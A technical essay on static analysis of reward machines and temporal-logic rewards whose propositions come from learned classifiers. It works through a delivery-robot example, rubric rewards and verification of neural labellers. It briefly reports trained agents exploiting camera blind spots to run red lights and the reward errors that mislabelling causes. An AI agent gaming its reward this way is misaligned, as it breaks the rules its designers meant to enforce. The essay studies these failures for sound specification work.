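# What static checks on reward machines and temporal-logic rewards prove when the propositions are learned

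## Reward machines, temporal-logic rewards and learned propositions

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment step by step and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the total reward it can expect. In most systems, someone writes code to compute the reward, and the agent can query this code but not inspect it. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) argued that showing the code's structure to the agent would speed up learning, and they proposed writing rewards as small finite-state machines called reward machines. People and programs can also examine the rules in these machines before training starts.

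Researchers call a reward non-Markovian if it depends on the history and not just on the latest step. For example, a robot that must fetch a package and bring it home should earn a reward for being at home only if it fetched the package first, so its present situation does not determine the reward. A reward machine supplies the necessary memory by moving between a few internal states, each of which stands for a stage of the task.

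In its simple form, with the propositions written out, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, P, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of states, and u₀ is the start state.
- F is a set of terminal states, which end the episode.
- P is a finite set of atomic propositions, true-or-false statements that the machine uses but does not define.
- δᵤ is the transition function. It takes the current state and the set of propositions true at this step, and returns the next state.
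- δᵣ is the reward function. It takes the same two inputs and returns a number.

The labelling function, which is not part of the tuple, maps what happened at a step (the old situation, the action and the new situation) to the set of propositions true at that step. This set is the step's label, and the labels of an episode, in order, form its label trace. The reward's skeleton is its explicit rules, without the procedures that decide whether the propositions are true. The skeleton and the label trace together determine everything else. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) defines the traversal as the one sequence of machine states that a given label trace produces.

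Toro Icarte and colleagues also define a more general machine, which is harder to analyse than the simple one. Its states return a function of the raw environment state and the action instead of a number, so the labels alone no longer determine the reward.

### A delivery task

A robot has to collect a package and bring it home without running a red light. Three propositions are enough to describe the task: g (the package was collected), h (the robot is at home) and v (the robot ran a red light). The task closely resembles the coffee-delivery example in Toro Icarte and colleagues, where the robot must avoid breaking a decoration instead of running a red light. The task's skeleton has four states.

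| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | contains g but not v | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | contains neither g nor v | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | contains h but not v | u_A | 1 |
| u₁ | contains neither h nor v | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | contains v | u_R | 0 |
| u_R | anything | u_R | 0 |

The accepting state u_A ends the episode. The rejecting state u_R is absorbing, meaning the machine never leaves it. The reward is the same whether the episode stops at u_R or continues.

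Here is one successful episode, label by label.

| Step | What happens | Label | State afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot switches on at home | {h} | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | It drives to the depot | { } | u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | It picks up the package | {g} | u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | It crosses a junction on green | { } | u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | It arrives home | {h} | u_A | 1 |

The label {h} occurs twice, but the robot receives a reward only the second time, because by then the machine is in u₁. If the robot had crossed the junction on red and the label at step 4 had been {v}, the machine would have moved to u_R, and the robot would have received no reward for arriving home.

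### The same task as a temporal formula

Instead of drawing the machine, a designer can write the task as a formula of linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. Such a formula is true or false of a whole label trace. It combines the atomic propositions with the ordinary connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not) and with four temporal operators:

- X φ, "next": there is a further step in the trace, and φ holds there.
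- F φ, "eventually": φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ, "always": φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ, "until": ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that one.

Only "next" and "until" are basic. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) defines F φ as "true until φ" and G φ as ¬F ¬φ. The delivery task becomes

F(g ∧ X F h) ∧ G ¬v.

The formula is true when the robot collects the package at some step, is at home at some strictly later step, and never runs a red light. G ¬v is a safety clause. It forbids an event and withholds the reward once a label reports that event.

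On the last step of a finite trace, X φ is false for any φ because there is no next step. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) calls this operator the strong next and distinguishes it from the weak next, which is true on the last step. Confusing the two, or reusing a formula meant for infinite traces, can change a task completely. For example, *NeuroSTAR* (2026) gives the formula φ ∧ G(φ → X ¬φ ∧ X X φ), which on infinite traces means "φ holds every other time step". No finite trace satisfies it, because each occurrence of φ requires φ to hold again two steps later, so an agent could never earn a reward that depended on it.

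Every LTLf formula compiles to a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying the formula. The automaton is like the machine in the delivery table, but it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of rewards. In the worst case, its number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though the delivery formula needs only four. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, turns the automaton into a reward machine by assigning 0 to ordinary transitions, a value such as 1 to entering an accepting terminal state, and a penalty as severe as minus infinity to entering a rejecting one. The delivery task uses 0 for the rejecting state instead.

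The formula and the delivery machine agree only because the episode ends at u_A. If the robot drove on after delivering and then ran a red light, the formula would be false for the longer trace, but the machine would already have given the reward. The timing of the reward also matters. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that if the reward is given after a fixed number of steps, and is 1 when the formula holds and 0 otherwise, the best policy for the reward is also the best policy for the formula. The delivery machine instead gives its reward on arrival. Many training methods discount later rewards, which might lead the robot to accept a slightly higher risk of running a red light to arrive sooner.

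### Checklists graded by a language model

A third kind of reward looks quite different but fits the same description. To train language models on open-ended questions, in medicine for example, developers write a rubric, a weighted checklist of criteria for a good answer, and ask another language model to judge which criteria an answer meets. The formula in Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, is

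r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not. Essential criteria weigh 1.0 in their experiments, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They phrase a pitfall as something to avoid ("the response avoids misinformation"), so that meeting it earns credit. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76.

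This is a skeleton with a single step, which is the whole answer. The criteria are the atomic propositions, and the label is the set of criteria judged true. One machine state is enough, as Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a one-state reward machine can express any Markovian reward.

Rubrics differ in how heavily they penalise bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that allows negative weights for undesirable properties, or pitfalls. If the judge does not find a pitfall, the formula adds the absolute value of its weight to the score. It then divides the total by the sum of all the weights' absolute values, which gives a score between 0 and 1. In both formulas, a pitfall lowers the score only by its share of the total weight. By contrast, in *V-Rubrics* (2026) a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit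 for the final answer and for all the positive criteria, which is much closer to a safety clause.

Some rubric rewards have no explicit formula to check, because the judge combines the criteria internally. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this approach, which they call implicit aggregation, by having the judge read all the criteria together and return one overall score. It gave their strongest results. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, so a designer who wants a reward that can be analyzed may have to give up some performance.

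### Where the propositions come from

In early work on reward machines, a programmer wrote the labelling function by hand, with full access to the simulator. In a grid world, "the agent is at the office" is a comparison of coordinates and cannot go wrong. Parac and colleagues call this the assumption of a perfect labelling function and regard it as a key limitation of most existing methods. The assumption rarely holds outside simulators. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car at a junction, which has to work out the colour of the light from noisy or obstructed sensors. The proposition v in the delivery task is of the same kind. In practice, a trained model called a learned labelling function is often used in place of the true one, and it can make mistakes.

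In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, GPT-4o in most of their tasks) reads a description of the task and writes both the reward machine and the Python functions that decide its propositions. A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person may approve or correct the result. The functions can contain bugs, but anyone can read and test them. According to the paper, the framework also accepts any other true-or-false test, including a query to another model, though the labels are then as fallible as that model.

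*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) relies on such queries throughout. A language model writes the propositions and the reward machine, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, labels each proposition true or false from pictures. Each query contains one question, such as "Is the drawer open?", and two reference pictures, one where the answer is yes and one where it is no. Querying a large model at every step of live training would cost too much, so *RM-VLM* trains a small classifier on the model's answers and uses that instead.

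In 114 of 120 runs, the generated reward machine was equivalent to an expert's, and the other six were malformed. Policy training, however, used the experts' propositions and machines. The proposition labels were 99.6% accurate overall in a simple grid world and 85.7% accurate in a robotic manipulation task, where accuracy fell to 59.0% for the proposition that a window is fully open. That proposition was true in about 36% of the frames, so labelling every frame false would have been about 64% accurate. To reduce the effect of labelling errors, the method tracks probabilities over machine states. It solved more tasks than methods whose rewards came from a vision-language model judging the whole task at once.

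*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) learns the propositions from the reward. The designer supplies the automaton but no labelling function. A neural network maps each observation to a probability for every symbol. These probabilities weight the automaton's transitions to give a distribution over its states, which determines a predicted reward. Each step is differentiable, so the gap between predicted and observed rewards can train the network. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) learns the automaton and the labelling function together, though its experiments assume that the number of symbols is known. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) applies the method to many temporal-logic tasks at once.

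Learning symbols this way is inherently ambiguous. One task in Umili and colleagues is to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order. The three are interchangeable in this task, so a network that always swaps the labels for pickaxe and door still correctly predicts when the task is complete. Umili and colleagues call such confusions unremovable reasoning shortcuts when no amount of data can rule them out, and they give an algorithm that finds them from the formula alone. A perfect fit to the rewards is therefore weak evidence that the labels mean what their names suggest.

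In these systems, the environment supplies the true reward during training, and the estimated machine state serves only as the agent's memory. Li and colleagues make the same assumption. In RM-VLM and rubric training, however, the learned labels determine the reward, so a wrong label produces a wrong reward.

A language-model judge usually evaluates rubric criteria, but *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a deterministic check for criteria where the relevant content can be extracted from the answer and compared with a known target. It uses a judge for the rest. A single label can therefore mix propositions of very different reliability.

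Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use no labels. Each transition of their machines has an arithmetic condition on the environment state, for instance that the robot's coordinates lie within a certain rectangle. The machine tests that condition directly, so there is no classifier to make errors. This requires the state to contain the relevant quantities, such as coordinates. Nobody knows how to write "ran a red light" as a short arithmetic condition on the pixels of a camera image, and tasks like this are the reason people use learned labels.

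### Static analysis

Static analysis means checking a program without running it. For a reward skeleton, it means establishing whether a property holds for every possible label trace, without running the agent or its environment. This is much stronger than testing. The critic model in ARM-FM may find mistakes in a draft, but its approval proves nothing about traces it did not check.

The delivery task shows why such a broad check is feasible. Its three propositions give eight possible labels, so there are 32,768 label traces of five steps, and infinitely many if the length has no limit. But from u₀ the machine can only stay, move to u₁ or move to u_R, and from u₁ it can only stay, move to u_A or move to u_R. Checking the eight labels in each of these two states, sixteen cases in all, therefore covers traces of every length. This works only because the number of states is finite, which also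 limits what a reward machine can express. For example, it cannot base the reward on how many times the agent has visited a place. A checklist has only one step to check. The rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues have 7 to 20 criteria, so each has between 128 and about a million possible labels, and a computer can try them all.

By default, "possible" covers every sequence of labels, including physically impossible ones, such as collecting the package at the depot while being at home. An analyst may rule these out with a label constraint, an assumed limit on which label traces can occur. Some systems have such a constraint built in. For example, the automata in Neural Reward Machines take exactly one symbol per step, so two symbols can never hold together. Krug and Neider's machines require slightly more work, because the analyst has to know which arithmetic conditions can be true at the same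 time. Krug and Neider use only logics in which an algorithm can always determine this, and they require that no state satisfy two conditions that lead to different machine states.

Four static checks bear directly on what a reward can pay:

- Reachability: whether any label trace leads to a state that pays.
- Monotonicity: whether the reward can fall when one more desired proposition is true and nothing else changes.
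- Safety: whether the machine can still pay after a label has reported a forbidden event.
- Termination and total reward: whether every episode must end, and how much a single episode can pay.

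## Proofs about labels and claims about the world

A check that covers every label trace also covers the traces that a bad classifier produces. Suppose the delivery robot acts for one episode. A perfect labelling function would turn the events into the true label trace, λ. The learned one turns them into the reported trace, λ̂, which may differ from λ at any step. The skeleton's rules define a function R from label traces to rewards. The skeleton takes only λ̂ as input, so the agent receives R(λ̂), whatever λ was.

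Suppose an analyst has proved that a property φ(λ, R(λ)) holds for every label trace λ. Then it also holds for the reported trace λ̂, however inaccurate the classifier is. The result, φ(λ̂, R(λ̂)), is a claim about labels because it links rewards to reported labels. A claim about the world links rewards to what really happened. It has the form φ(λ, R(λ̂)), where λ is now the true trace. The skeleton contains no information about how the two traces are related, so to prove such a claim the analyst also has to assume that λ̂ matches λ in some respect.

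The two claims are the same when φ concerns only the reward. For example, the delivery machine gives reward only on entering u_A, which ends the episode, so an episode's total reward cannot exceed 1, regardless of what the robot does or what the classifier outputs.

Even a claim about labels depends on two things in the surrounding system. The classifier has to output a set of the machine's propositions at every step, which a language-model judge fails to do if the code cannot parse its answer. A default value fixes that. The system also has to run the skeleton on the reported labels without changing them. Parac, Ardon and colleagues do not do this in *RM-VLM*, where the main reward at each step is the change in the total reward that the machine is expected to have given so far, averaged over a probability distribution on its states. Suppose this distribution puts the delivery machine in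 u₁ with certainty, the detector reports v, and the known error rates imply that such a report is right two times in three. A third of the probability stays in u₁, so the robot still receives about a third of the reward when it gets home, whereas the machine in the delivery table would give it none. The proof about that machine remains correct, but it no longer describes the reward that the agent receives.

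### Two readings of one sentence

Read as a claim about labels, "once the robot has run a red light, it receives no reward" means that the reward is 0 from the first label containing v onwards. The delivery table proves this, since a label containing v gives reward 0 and leads to u_R, where every reward is 0. No label containing v can arrive after the machine reaches u_A, because the episode ends there.

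The sentence is about junctions and traffic lights if we read it as a claim about the world. In step 4 of the successful five-step episode, the robot crosses a junction on its way home with the package. The table below varies that step. All the other labels are correct.

| Step 4 | Reported label | Reward at home | Claim about labels | Claim about the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot runs the red light | {v} | 0 | holds | holds |
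| Robot runs the red light | { } | 1 | holds | fails |
| Robot crosses on green | {v} | 0 | holds | holds |
| Robot crosses on green | { } | 1 | holds | holds |

Only the false negative in the second row makes the claim about the world false. The false positive in the third row denies the robot a reward it had earned, but the claim does not guarantee a reward for every legitimate delivery. The claim holds of real events if, whenever the robot runs a red light, the label at that step or an earlier one contains v. Errors about g and h do not affect it. False positives for g can, however, falsify the claim "the robot is rewarded only if it collected the package", while errors about v cannot. The classifier's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which claims hold.

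Li and colleagues trained agents on nearly the same task, with a package, a road and a traffic light. The agent had only a forward-facing camera, so it could not see the light when it reversed into the junction. Agents that treated a classifier's labels as correct often ran the red light this way, because reversing got them through faster. The experiment based the reward on the true labels. If it had used labels from a classifier limited to the same camera, the classifier would probably have missed many of these violations, and the claim about labels would have held in every episode.

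### Three logical forms

Whether a proof survives a learned labelling function depends mostly on its logical form. Static proofs about rewards take three main forms:

- Universal: every label trace satisfies φ.
- Constrained: every label trace that obeys a label constraint C satisfies φ.
- Existential: some label trace satisfies φ.

A universal proof holds for any classifier, because we can substitute λ̂ for λ as described above. Universal proofs include impossibility proofs, such as a proof that no label trace leads out of u_R.

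A constrained proof is the natural choice when some traces could never occur in practice. Suppose the depot (g) is far from the robot's home (h), so that g and h never hold together. Under this constraint, F(g ∧ F h) and F(g ∧ X F h) are equivalent, and a designer might choose the shorter formula. But the proof applies only if the reported labels satisfy the constraint, not just the robot's true location. A single false report of g while the robot is at home satisfies the shorter formula, so the task counts as complete.

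Separately queried classifiers can easily produce the label {g, h}, even when g and h cannot both be true. If the detectors for g and h err independently and each has the 99% sensitivity and specificity that Parac and colleagues use in a worked example, {g, h} appears at about 1% of the steps that the robot spends at home. Parac and colleagues also assume that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own detector, which they describe as common in work on noisy labels. A model built on that assumption gives {g, h} a positive probability whenever g and h each have a positive probability, so it cannot express the constraint that they never occur together.

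*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) measured how often classifiers break logical constraints on their labels. It used 22 driving videos in which people had given each road user and traffic light a subset of 41 labels, and added 243 constraints, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". The constraints permit about 5 million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible label sets, or one in 440,000. All the human-made labels satisfied them. Six video models, state of the art at the time, each scored all 41 labels with a single network, yet they broke at least one constraint in more than 90% of their predictions. Models that were better at detection did not reliably commit fewer violations.

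The 90% figure is partly a product of the set-up. The detectors were weak by present standards, and a prediction counted as a violation if it broke any one of 243 constraints. Two of the constraints require labels to be present, so a model that output no labels would have failed every time. Where the world obeys a constraint, each violation needs at least one wrong label, so accurate classifiers rarely break constraints. In the simple grid world that Parac, Ardon and colleagues use, every object has a shape, so predicting "red" without "circle" or "triangle" breaks a constraint. The vision-language model's error rates on these three propositions add up to 1.5%, so at most 1.5% of frames can break it. But a proof that assumes the constraint needs it to hold throughout the episode. Episodes in that dataset last 47 steps on average, so the 1.5% limit allows up to about 0.7 violations per episode.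 For the robotic task, where the error rate on one proposition is 41%, the same calculation gives no useful limit.

Constraints can also fail to hold in the world or in the labels that people assign. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere. They also dropped the constraint that nothing can move both towards and away from the camera car at once, because errors in the human labels violated it.

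A designer can force the labels to satisfy a constraint. Giunchiglia and colleagues added a final step that turns any forbidden prediction into a permitted one, and *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes "shield layers" inside a network that give forbidden outputs zero probability. If the labelling function includes both the classifier and the correction, a constrained proof applies without further assumptions. Penalising violations during training doesn't give this guarantee. A forced constraint makes the labels consistent but not necessarily correct. If the classifier outputs "red and green" for a red light, the correction may delete "red". In *ROAD-R*, the best model used both a training penalty and the final step, and its detection score rose only from 30.8 to 31.8.

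*RM-VLM* leaves the reported labels unchanged and applies the constraints when it estimates the machine's state. For example, it can rule out a shape without a colour and treat such a report as a detection error. The machines also encode physical preconditions, so a false report that a locked drawer is open cannot complete the task. When the task was to open a drawer and a window, agents succeeded 98% of the time with this method, 59% when the system treated the labels as correct, and 49% when it tracked probabilities without the constraints. When the task was to close and lock both, they succeeded 53% of the time with this method and 97% with true labels. The constraints can evidently correct many labelling errors, but not all.

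An existential proof is the weakest of the three forms once the labels are learned. The trace {g}, {h} takes the delivery machine to u_A, so some label trace earns reward. For the agent to be rewarded, a real episode has to produce that trace or another one that earns reward. If the classifier never outputs g, this cannot happen, however many packages the robot collects. A single recorded episode that earned reward shows that it can happen, so testing can establish this claim, though it cannot establish a universal one. However, labelling errors may have produced the trace in that episode. In the robotic task, the vision-language model recognised only 40% of the frames in which the window was fully open, and 57% of its "fully open" labels were wrong, so an agent could well be rewarded for a window that is not fully open.

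### Reasoning with undefined predicates

Researchers in program synthesis also prove properties of formulas whose predicates and functions they leave undefined. *Temporal Stream Logic* (Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues, 2017) extends temporal logic with predicates applied to data, such as p(x), and with updates, such as [y ← f(x)], which stores the result of f(x) in the memory cell y. A synthesis program searches for a controller that satisfies the formula for every input and every possible definition of p and f, and a programmer supplies the definitions afterwards. The method produced a music player for Android phones and a driving controller for a racing simulator.

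Like a proof over all label traces, the guarantee is universal but doesn't show that the programmer's tests are correct. The music player's specification requires the app to pause whenever the user leaves it while music is playing. If the programmer's test for "music is playing" always returns false, the controller still satisfies its specification, even though the music may continue after the user leaves.

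Because of this generality, no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether a suitable controller exists, as Finkbeiner and colleagues prove. A predicate has to give the same answer whenever it receives the same data, so the synthesis program has to keep track of all the data it has applied the predicate to, which can grow without limit. Whether some execution satisfies a formula is also undecidable in general. Finkbeiner, Heim and Passing (2021), in *Temporal Stream Logic modulo Theories*, prove that no procedure can be relied on to confirm every satisfiable formula, and none can be relied on to reject every unsatisfiable one. They also allow axioms that restrict what the predicates can mean, much as a label constraint restricts traces. Axioms for equality or addition do not make the problem decidable, although some restricted classes of formulas are easier.

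Reward skeletons avoid this difficulty because they store no data and their propositions take no arguments, so an analyst has only finitely many combinations of state and label to check. However, the analysis models the classifier more coarsely, because it assumes the classifier could output any label at any step. A trained network with fixed weights and no randomness is a fixed function, even if nobody knows which one, and always gives the same output for the same input.

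A small example in *Temporal Stream Logic* shows the effect of this difference. The environment promises that p(x) will be true at some time, and the controller must ensure that p(y) is true at some time, where y is a memory cell it controls. The controller can do this by waiting until p(x) is true and copying x into y. If p(x) and p(y) are free propositions, this solution fails, because the environment can make p(y) false forever. Finkbeiner and colleagues first search for a controller using free propositions. If the search succeeds, the controller is also correct for fixed predicates. A failure may be spurious, so they look for inconsistent answers from the environment, add a rule against each one they find, and search again. This procedure can be slow. One example needed nine rounds of added rules and about half an hour, and another did not finish in 10,000 seconds.

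The same asymmetry applies to rewards. Suppose a writing agent earns a reward of 1 whenever its second draft meets a criterion that its first draft did not, and a designer wants to know whether it can earn this by submitting the same text twice. It can if the labels are free, because the trace { }, {c} earns the reward, but not if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. A universal property proved with free labels therefore also holds for any fixed classifier, but free labels can produce false alarms and can make an existential claim look true when no fixed classifier could realise it. This difference disappears if every input in an episode is new, because some fixed function can then produce any given label trace.

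Treating the classifier as a fixed function is also an assumption, and it is often false. A language-model judge that samples its answers may label the same text differently on different runs. In two of their environments, Li and colleagues kept training the classifiers while the agent learned, so the function kept changing. Proofs that hold for every possible sequence of labels cover both cases.

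Leaving labels free is cautious because it allows any sequence of answers. Assuming that the answers are independent, however, made a system studied by Li and colleagues far too confident. Its agent looks for gold and believes that a certain cell contains it with probability 0.3. If the system treats each dig there as separate evidence, its estimate that the agent has found gold rises to 0.51 after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. The true probability stays at 0.3, since digging again doesn't change whether the cell contains gold. Agents in this system dug in the same cell repeatedly.

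### Neural networks as specifications

Sometimes an analyst can replace an assumption about the classifier with a proof about it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, describe how to do this for a program s that calls a neural network. They start by proving

∀h. Φ(h) ⇒ Ψ(s(h)),

which means that any component h with property Φ gives the whole program property Ψ. They then prove, with separate tools, that the actual network has property Φ. Their example is a car that a network steers along a road in a crosswind. The car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 unit per time step, the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, and the network's output stays within a certain range of a simple formula. A solver can check the last condition for the trained network. The limit on the sensor's error remains an assumption about the world.

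In a reward, s is the skeleton and h is the labelling function. If Φ is the constraint that the propositions g and h never appear together, it concerns only the classifier's outputs, so a solver could in principle check it for every possible image. Daggitt and colleagues report that specialised solvers can handle some networks with up to millions of neurons. The 31-billion-parameter vision-language model in *RM-VLM* is probably far too large for these solvers, but the small classifiers trained on its answers might not be.

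A claim about the world needs a different kind of Φ, for example that the classifier reports v whenever the robot really runs a red light, a condition with no known formula over pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose to let a second network stand in for the missing formula. They want to prove that a self-driving car brakes when a stop sign appears. They train a network g to recognise stop signs, call it a specification network, and state the property of the driving network f as

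if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A program translates both networks into arithmetic constraints, and a solver searches for an image x on which g outputs "yes" and f does not brake. If the solver shows that no such image exists, the property holds for all images, including ones nobody has taken. Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks that classified handwritten digits and traffic signs. One property required the classifier to choose a given class whenever the specification network recognised it. The property held for all the traffic-sign classifiers, which they attribute to the images' low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. For the digits, the solver ran out of time once and found counterexamples in all the other cases. A specification network can also define which inputs are realistic. Xie and colleagues trained a network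 to reproduce its input, so that large errors would indicate unfamiliar images, and restricted another property to images it reproduced well. The counterexamples then looked like digits instead of the random noise the solver had often found without the restriction.

These proofs check one network against another. If neither network recognises a stop sign covered in snow, the proof can succeed even though the car will not stop. A specification network that never outputs "yes" would make the property true of every driving network. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their tests use a network to decide the class of an image "instead of the actual label". They suggest three sources of trustworthy specification networks. Developers could train them on different data from the network under test, preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared errors. Researchers and companies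 could publish them in public repositories. Regulators or certification bodies, such as Germany's TÜV, could supply them as official references.

The objection is right about what the proof leaves open, but a successful proof still limits how often f misses stop signs. It shows that f brakes at every image g recognises as a stop sign, so f can miss only signs that g also misses, and its miss rate is at most g's. This holds even if the two networks share all their training data. Training them on different data makes the solver more likely to expose f's mistakes, but once the proof succeeds, the limit depends only on how often g misses signs. The proof is useful if g is easier to test than f, which is plausible for a network that answers a single yes-or-no question and that many developers use.

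In the delivery task, g would be a second detector of red-light violations, and f would be the classifier that reports v. After a successful proof, the classifier would miss only violations that g also misses. The miss rate of g would then give a limit on how often the robot is rewarded after running a red light. Someone has to measure that rate against true labels in the situations the trained robot gets into, which a solver cannot do.

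## Reachability of the states that pay reward

The most basic check on a reward skeleton is whether an agent can earn any reward from it. A misplaced negation or a missing transition can cut off the part of the machine that gives reward, and an agent could then train for days without receiving any. An analyst can find such faults by treating the machine as a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are transitions. Each edge has a guard, a formula over the propositions that is true for exactly the labels that take the machine along that edge. In the delivery task, the edge from u₀ to u₁ has the guard g ∧ ¬v.

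The check has four steps:

1. Test whether each guard is satisfiable, meaning that at least one label makes it true. If the analyst assumes a label constraint, the label must satisfy the constraint too.
2. Delete every edge whose guard fails this test.
3. Search forwards from the start state along the remaining edges and mark each state on the way. A paying edge that leaves an unmarked state can never pay.
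4. Search backwards from the paying edges that the agent can still use. If this search misses a marked state, no reward can follow once the machine is in that state.

In the delivery machine, every guard is satisfiable and the forward search marks all four states. The backward search starts at the edge from u₁ to u_A and finds u₁ and u₀. It does not find u_A, where the episode is over, or u_R, where the safety clause is meant to withhold the reward. A state with no reward ahead may be a fault or may be what the designer intended, and a person has to decide which. A breadth-first search helps with that decision by also giving a shortest label trace to each state, such as {g}, {h} for u_A.

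Both searches take time proportional to the number of states plus the number of edges. Testing the guards can take longer, because k propositions give 2ᵏ possible labels, and deciding whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable is NP-complete. The form of the guards often makes this easy. The prompt that Parac and Ardon use to generate machines specifies guards in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or". Such a guard is unsatisfiable only if every alternative contains some proposition together with its negation, so one pass over the text is enough to check it. This check is not enough when there is a label constraint, because the same label must satisfy both the guard and the constraint.

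The number of states can also grow quickly. For a task with independent sub-goals, Parac and Ardon generate one small machine per sub-goal and combine them, so four machines of three states each give up to 81 combined states. Constraints that span several steps can also add states. In one of their environments, the agent can pick up each of six objects only once. An analysis that uses this fact has to track which objects are gone, which multiplies the number of states by up to 2⁶, or 64.

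The guard tests also show whether the machine is well formed. Krug and Neider require that no input lead to two different states and that every input satisfy at least one guard in every state, which they call completeness. If a machine is incomplete, some label has no defined next state, and the analyst cannot prove anything about traces that contain it until someone adds a default.

### What the two verdicts prove

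A proof that no label trace reaches a state that gives reward holds for any classifier, because it covers every possible label trace. Unlike the safety guarantee in the delivery task, it also holds under belief tracking. Belief moves from one state to another only if some label could move the machine between them, so a state that no label trace reaches always has probability zero.

Creus Castanver and colleagues, for example, print a reward machine for collecting wood, stone, iron and a diamond, in that order, in a world like Minecraft. The transition list is correct in outline, with wood leading from u₀ to u₁, stone from u₁ to u₂, and so on. But the reward list attaches all four rewards to edges from u₀ to u₁, and only the wood edge exists there. As printed, the machine gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing for the rest, even with a perfect diamond detector. The diamond edge also leads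 to a state, u₄, that is not declared in the machine. A mechanical check would have found both faults. The trained agent did learn the whole task, so the printed machine probably differs from the one that ran, though the environment also added its own reward for the diamond.

A verdict that a state that gives reward is reachable is much weaker than a verdict that it is unreachable. This follows from a general theorem that *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses as background. If one model can match every behaviour of another, then any property that holds for all behaviours of the first also holds for all behaviours of the second. A skeleton with unrestricted labels can match everything the same skeleton does when a real environment and classifier supply the labels. So if no trace reaches the state in the unrestricted skeleton, none does in the real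 system, but a trace found in the unrestricted skeleton may not exist in the real system.

The search may find an edge reachable even though the agent can't take it, and one reason is that the environment never produces the required sequence of labels. Another machine from Creus Castanver and colleagues covers a task with two locked doors. After the second door opens, picking up a ball gives a reward of 1 and entering the goal room gives 0.3. Both edges lead to a final state that gives no further reward. The search finds the ball edge reachable. But if the ball is inside the goal room, the agent normally has to enter the room first and so receives only 0.3, unless it can reach the ball from the doorway. Labelling errors are not the cause, because the labels come from ordinary code that reads the simulator.

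Labelling errors are the other reason: a learned classifier may never report the required label, or report it only by mistake.

### A dead edge that a classifier revives

Suppose the delivery machine has an extra edge from u₀ to u_A with the guard g ∧ h ∧ ¬v and a reward of 1. To keep the machine deterministic, the guard from u₀ to u₁ becomes g ∧ ¬h ∧ ¬v. A designer could easily add the extra edge by accident, because the automaton for the shorter formula F(g ∧ F h) contains it. Under the constraint that g and h never hold together, the extra edge's guard is unsatisfiable, so the check marks the edge as dead.

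The running machine still contains the edge, so a single false report of g at home earns the full reward. With the independent, 99% accurate detectors from before, about 1% of the steps at home produce one. If errors are also independent from step to step, a robot that waits at home for 50 steps has a 39% chance of earning the reward.

A dead edge can distort training even if the classifier never makes this mistake. Parac and Ardon add a shaping reward to speed up learning, and it depends on a value computed for each machine state. The value of u is the largest 0.9 × (r + value of u′) over all outgoing edges, where r is the edge's reward and u′ its destination, and terminal states have value 0. This includes edges whose guards no label can satisfy. In the original delivery machine, u₁ has value 0.9 and u₀ has value 0.81. With their discount factor of 0.99, collecting the package then earns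 a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.81, or 0.081. The dead edge raises the value of u₀ to 0.9, so collecting the package earns −0.009, the same as staying in u₀. Shaping of this kind doesn't change which policy is best, but the robot loses the early reward for collecting the package.

One repair is to analyse the machine without the constraint. All eight labels are then possible, so the search finds that {g, h} earns the reward in one step, and the designer can remove the edge. The disadvantage is that this analysis also raises false alarms about labels that cannot occur. In the simple grid world of Parac and Ardon, five propositions for colours and shapes give 32 labels, but only seven can occur because the agent is always on either an empty cell or an object with one colour and one shape. An unconstrained analysis would also raise alarms about the other 25.

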